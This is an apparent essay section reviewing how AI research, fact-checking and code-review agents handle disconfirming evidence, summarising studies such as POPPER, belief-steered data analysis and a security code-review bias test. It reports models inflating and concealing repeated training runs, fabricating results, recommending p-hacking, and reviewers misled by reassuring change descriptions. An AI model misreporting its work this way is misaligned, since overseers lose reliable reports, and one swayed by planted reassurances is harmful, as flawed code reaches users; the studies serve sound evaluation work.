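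The quoted criteria don't cover deferring to a user who has a good reason. For a search agent, this matters as much as resisting a user who has a bad one. If the engineer replies, "It can't be the load balancer, we switched it off at noon," the agent should check the record and, if the engineer is right, change its answer.

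## What happens in research, fact-checking and code-review agents

In the invented outage, a single change record can settle whether the engineer is right. Testing a hypothesis is even easier in games such as FalsifyBench, because a referee answers every test immediately. A biologist studying whether a gene affects the immune system must first decide what would count as an answer, and may not learn for years whether that answer was right. A disconfirmation step that works in a puzzle may therefore be much less helpful to agents that analyse data, check claims or review code.

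### Testing a hypothesis with POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a research agent inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. POPPER tests a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" in five steps.

1. A design agent works out what the data should look like if the hypothesis is false. If ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, for example, its activity should not rise and fall with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent can see which datasets exist and what their columns are called, but not the data, so it cannot pick a test whose result it already knows.
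2. The design agent criticises and revises its plan. A relevance check then scores how strongly the prediction follows from the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no relationship), and the program discards plans with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes code to run the test and reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
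5. If the product reaches 10, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. If not, it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The paper's worked example fits κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the evidence by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier tests found. The product of the e-values then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so POPPER can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. An agent that ran up to five independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.1 would accept a false hypothesis 41% of the time.

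For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions with proteins in the pathway and found none (p = 1), which left the product at 0.5. The second found that the genes' activity was correlated across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and POPPER seems to have halved the product as a result, judging by the later total. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, raised the product to 30.8 (p = 0.00047), and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

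Despite its name, POPPER mainly looks for support for the user's hypothesis, and its contribution is to make that support hard to obtain. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, and each success counts as evidence for the user's hypothesis. In the outage, it would try to refute the claim that the database upgrade had nothing to do with the failure. A test that finds nothing can at most halve the evidence. The final verdict can be "validated" or "not validated", but not "refuted".

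Huang, Jin and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on three sets of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench contains 86 published findings from six fields, and the other two sets concern genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The table gives the results in that order.

| Method | False hypotheses accepted (limit 10%) | True hypotheses accepted |
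|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| Ordinary coding agent | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |
| Coding agent with self-critique | 11.7%, 10.0%, 6.7% | 48%, 18%, 7% |

The second and third rows each remove one part of POPPER, and both parts matter. Without the relevance check, the system accepted about four times as many false hypotheses about interleukin-2, because a test that has little to do with the hypothesis can still produce a low p-value. No row isolates the effect of trying to refute the hypothesis. Measuring that would require a version that ran the same number of tests with the same statistics but chose the tests in some other way.

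Whether POPPER stays within the 10% limit also depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes relevant tests and valid p-values, which a weak model doesn't produce. In the researchers' analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common causes were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and badly designed tests (28%).

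Shuffled data makes the test easier than real research. Shuffling removes every relationship, but false hypotheses in biology often come with real but misleading correlations. Two genes may be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other, and POPPER would count that correlation as evidence.

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians, who all had doctorates or were working towards them, also tried the interleukin-2 task. POPPER was 9.7 times faster than they were and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Its error rates did not differ significantly from theirs, though nine people are too few to reveal a modest difference. POPPER uses more computation than a simpler agent, because it may run five tests and the execution agent can take up to 14 steps on each.

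### Agents that expect a certain result

POPPER's design agent cannot see the data, but its execution agent can, and decides how to clean the data and which statistical test to run. Choices like these can reverse a finding, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and a belief. For instance, when the question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, some agents had a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously.

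Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 to report. The study covered four questions, with 20 agents for each belief. On immigration, the two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Scrambling the data so that there was no effect to find still left a gap between the agents 40% as large as their original one.

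The beliefs made almost no difference in the first round. The difference grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which analysis to report. In one pair of runs, both agents first saw small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent controlled for differences between countries, which it suspected were distorting the results. Adding the controls is good practice, but the agent did it only because the results conflicted with its belief.

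Criticism from a separate reviewer did not remove the gap. Reviewer agents criticised each report, and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the revised analysis had a major methodological error. It passed 137 of the 160, and the gap described above is among those 137. Human experts rated a sample of 40 analyses, and for 31 of them, most of the raters gave a pass. The reviewers saw a summary of the one reported analysis but not the other 99, so they could not tell that the agent had picked the most agreeable result. A run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a user could cheaply repeat it until the answer suits them.

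Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration data in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* and found that a stated belief had much less effect. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and checked whether each run's conclusion supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

| Agent | Supported the hypothesis: neutral prompt | Anti-immigration belief | Instruction to select supporting results |
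|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 runs | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The changes under the stated belief were no larger than chance could produce, and the average estimates barely moved. Telling Claude Code to select results that fitted the hypothesis reversed its conclusions, although its estimates stayed much the same.

Several differences in design could explain why the two experiments disagree. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao and colleagues also made each agent pick a single result from 100, and much of the bias arose in that choice, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything an agent ran. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models, though Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4.

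Neither experiment compares agents with and without a disconfirmation step, but both suggest that asking for more evidence would miss much of the problem, because these agents had already produced the contrary results themselves. One remedy is to fix in advance what would count as support, such as "at least four of the six effects are negative and significant". Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal largely to plans that left out such a rule. Their figures also show that a written rule is not enough. Of the 20 runs with the instruction to select supporting results, 8 had an explicit rule, and at least 6 of those 8 still supported the hypothesis. The rule would be harder for an agent to get around if a program applied it.

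Miao and colleagues propose a different check, which uses the agents' bias instead of fighting it. They run many agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral beliefs, keep every analysis that passes review, and see where a reported result falls among them. Its m-value is

m = 2 × (the share of analyses at least as far out in the same direction).

If 2% of the analyses gave a result as high as the reported one or higher, the m-value would be 0.04. On the immigration question, 4,392 analyses cost about $100 to produce, and 71% of them found a negative effect. The middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have little idea how fragile its result was. A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because if most of the analyses share a flaw, one that avoids it will look like an outlier.

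Reviewers can also catch more if they see how an agent reached its result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an auditor model reads the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate output. In pilot runs, some agents had confidently reported results they had made up, and others had recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. A reviewer who saw only the final report could easily miss either problem.

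The pressure to please also exists in real use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, meaning changes to an analysis that make a chance result look significant, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user had asked whether there were valid reasons to justify removing a date. The paper doesn't report how often the agent did this.

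An agent may skip a disconfirmation step that is added as an instruction. In the same paper, the agent loaded some of its instructions only when they seemed relevant, and an instruction it never loaded had no effect and raised no error. Its answers were less often correct on a question-and-answer forum, where no template constrained them, though forum questions may also be harder.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

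The newest models can misreport evidence even when they understand it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026, Epoch AI) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

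Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. With ten repeats, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats there at all. Both also exaggerated how new the methods were.

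Owen and Bye don't mention requiring the models to look for evidence against their own methods, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would have helped. There is some reason to doubt it, because according to the transcripts, both models already recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores and ran them anyway. Having a program rerun the final method several times with new random settings and report the average would probably help more. This would take extra GPU time but wouldn't depend on the agent's honesty.

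A later model in the same test made the opposite mistake. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, started to implement the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results. SDPO works, so those results were more likely due to a fault in the implementation than in the idea. Research agents will often face this problem, because first attempts at good ideas frequently fail. An agent told to take negative results seriously could abandon good ideas even sooner.

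### Searching for both sides of a claim

Fact-checking agents usually have a more definite task, to decide whether a given claim is true. Developers already design some of them to search for evidence on both sides. The standing prompt in *OpenFC* (2026) tells the agent to look for evidence that could support the claim and evidence that could contradict it. The agent can conclude that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, doesn't settle it or is seriously conflicting. It must stop searching once it has enough evidence to justify a decision.

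*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guidance based on the methods of human fact-checkers. Its file on confirmation bias requires agents to search for counter-evidence and adds a self-check before the verdict. Other files cover how to break up a claim, judge sources, trace statistics and interpret a lack of evidence.

The overall accuracy of either system doesn't show what the search for counter-evidence contributes. To measure that, a developer would have to compare *OpenFC* with a version whose prompt asks only for supporting evidence, and the expert guidance with a version that omits the file on counter-evidence. If the agent decides when to open such files, the developer would also have to check that it opened this one, given what happened with the A/B testing agent.

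*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the direction of the search. A model first writes an imaginary fact-checking passage about the claim, which the system then uses to find real documents. The passage supports the claim in one condition, refutes it in another, and presents both sides in a third. Every later stage, from ranking the documents to predicting the verdict, is the same. The researchers expected a one-sided passage to pull the evidence, and then the verdict, in its own direction.

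The design also lets an agent search for both sides with little extra computation, because it replaces one slanted passage with one balanced passage. Running separate searches for support and refutation would take about twice as much computation, but it might find documents that a balanced query would rank too low.

Comparing search strategies requires measuring accuracy on true and false claims separately. In a hypothetical example, an agent searching for support correctly judges 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, while an agent searching for refutations correctly judges 60% and 80%. Both score 70% on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, which hides the biases that two-sided searching might correct. But if 80% of the claims that reach a newsroom are false, the first agent will be right 58% of the time and the second 76%. If most of the claims are true, the first agent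 will do better.

Xiao and Yu tested their instructions only on wrong guesses, and Ravishankara used popular misconceptions, so we can learn little from their experiments about how often searching for refutations would make a fact-checker reject a true claim.

### Code review with a reassuring description

A code reviewer usually reads a description of a change along with the change itself, and the description may say that the code is safe. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a claim matters. They gave four models 247 real files with known security flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw, and asked whether each file was vulnerable. Some prompts were neutral, while others stated firmly that the code had no such flaw.

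When a model flagged a flawed file, the researchers also checked by hand whether it had found the actual flaw. The last column of the table shows the share of all flawed files where the model found the flaw.

| Model | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Flawed files flagged, neutral → reassuring | Actual flaw found, neutral → reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 97.2% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 3.2% |
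| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% → 8.5% | 19.8% → 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.2% | 96.8% → 53.8% | 32.8% → 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.8% | 95.5% → 79.4% | 40.5% → 36.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop in detection of 16 to 93 percentage points, comes from the middle column and overstates the harm done by the reassurance. With a neutral prompt, the models flagged the fixed files almost as often as the flawed ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was close to 1 and a developer could learn almost nothing from it. The drop in real flaws found was about 28 points for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less than 4 for the other two models. With DeepSeek V3, the reassurance mostly suppressed complaints about things other than the flaw.

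Prompts suggesting that a file did contain a flaw had a much smaller effect, raising false alarms on the fixed files by 1 to 14 points. Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongly lopsided. But some of the difference must come from the starting rate of false alarms, because a model that already flags 97% of harmless files can rise by at most 3 points.

The researchers chose these four old models to balance performance against cost, but they also tested two working review products on changes with known flaws and reassuring descriptions. GitHub Copilot, using GPT-4, approved or gave an unclear verdict on 12 of 34 changes. When told to ignore the description and look only at the code, it recommended rejecting all 12. Claude Code failed to reject 16 of 17 changes under at least one reassuring description. After the researchers deleted the description, it rejected 11 of the 16.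 When they also told it to ignore the other notes attached to the change, it rejected four of the remaining five. Some of its reviews still referred to those notes, which suggests that deleting a claim is more reliable than telling a model to disregard it.

The recovery figures may overstate how well the remedies work, because the researchers reran only the reviews that had failed. A reviewer whose verdicts vary from run to run would get some of those right on a second attempt even without a remedy. The researchers also tested the remedies only on flawed changes. A reviewer that ignores descriptions might reject many safe changes too, since the models in the first experiment flagged most of the fixed files even with a neutral prompt. Developers tend to stop reading reviews when many safe changes are rejected.

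Both remedies hide or discount the suggested answer, as the two-model version in *Ask Don't Tell* does, but neither requires the reviewer to look for evidence against it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a search for flaws in the author's argument would add. Hiding the description requires no extra model calls if a developer does it from the start, but the reviewer loses whatever the description explains about the purpose of the change. A program could have the model review the code alone first and then compare its findings with the description, which requires a second call.
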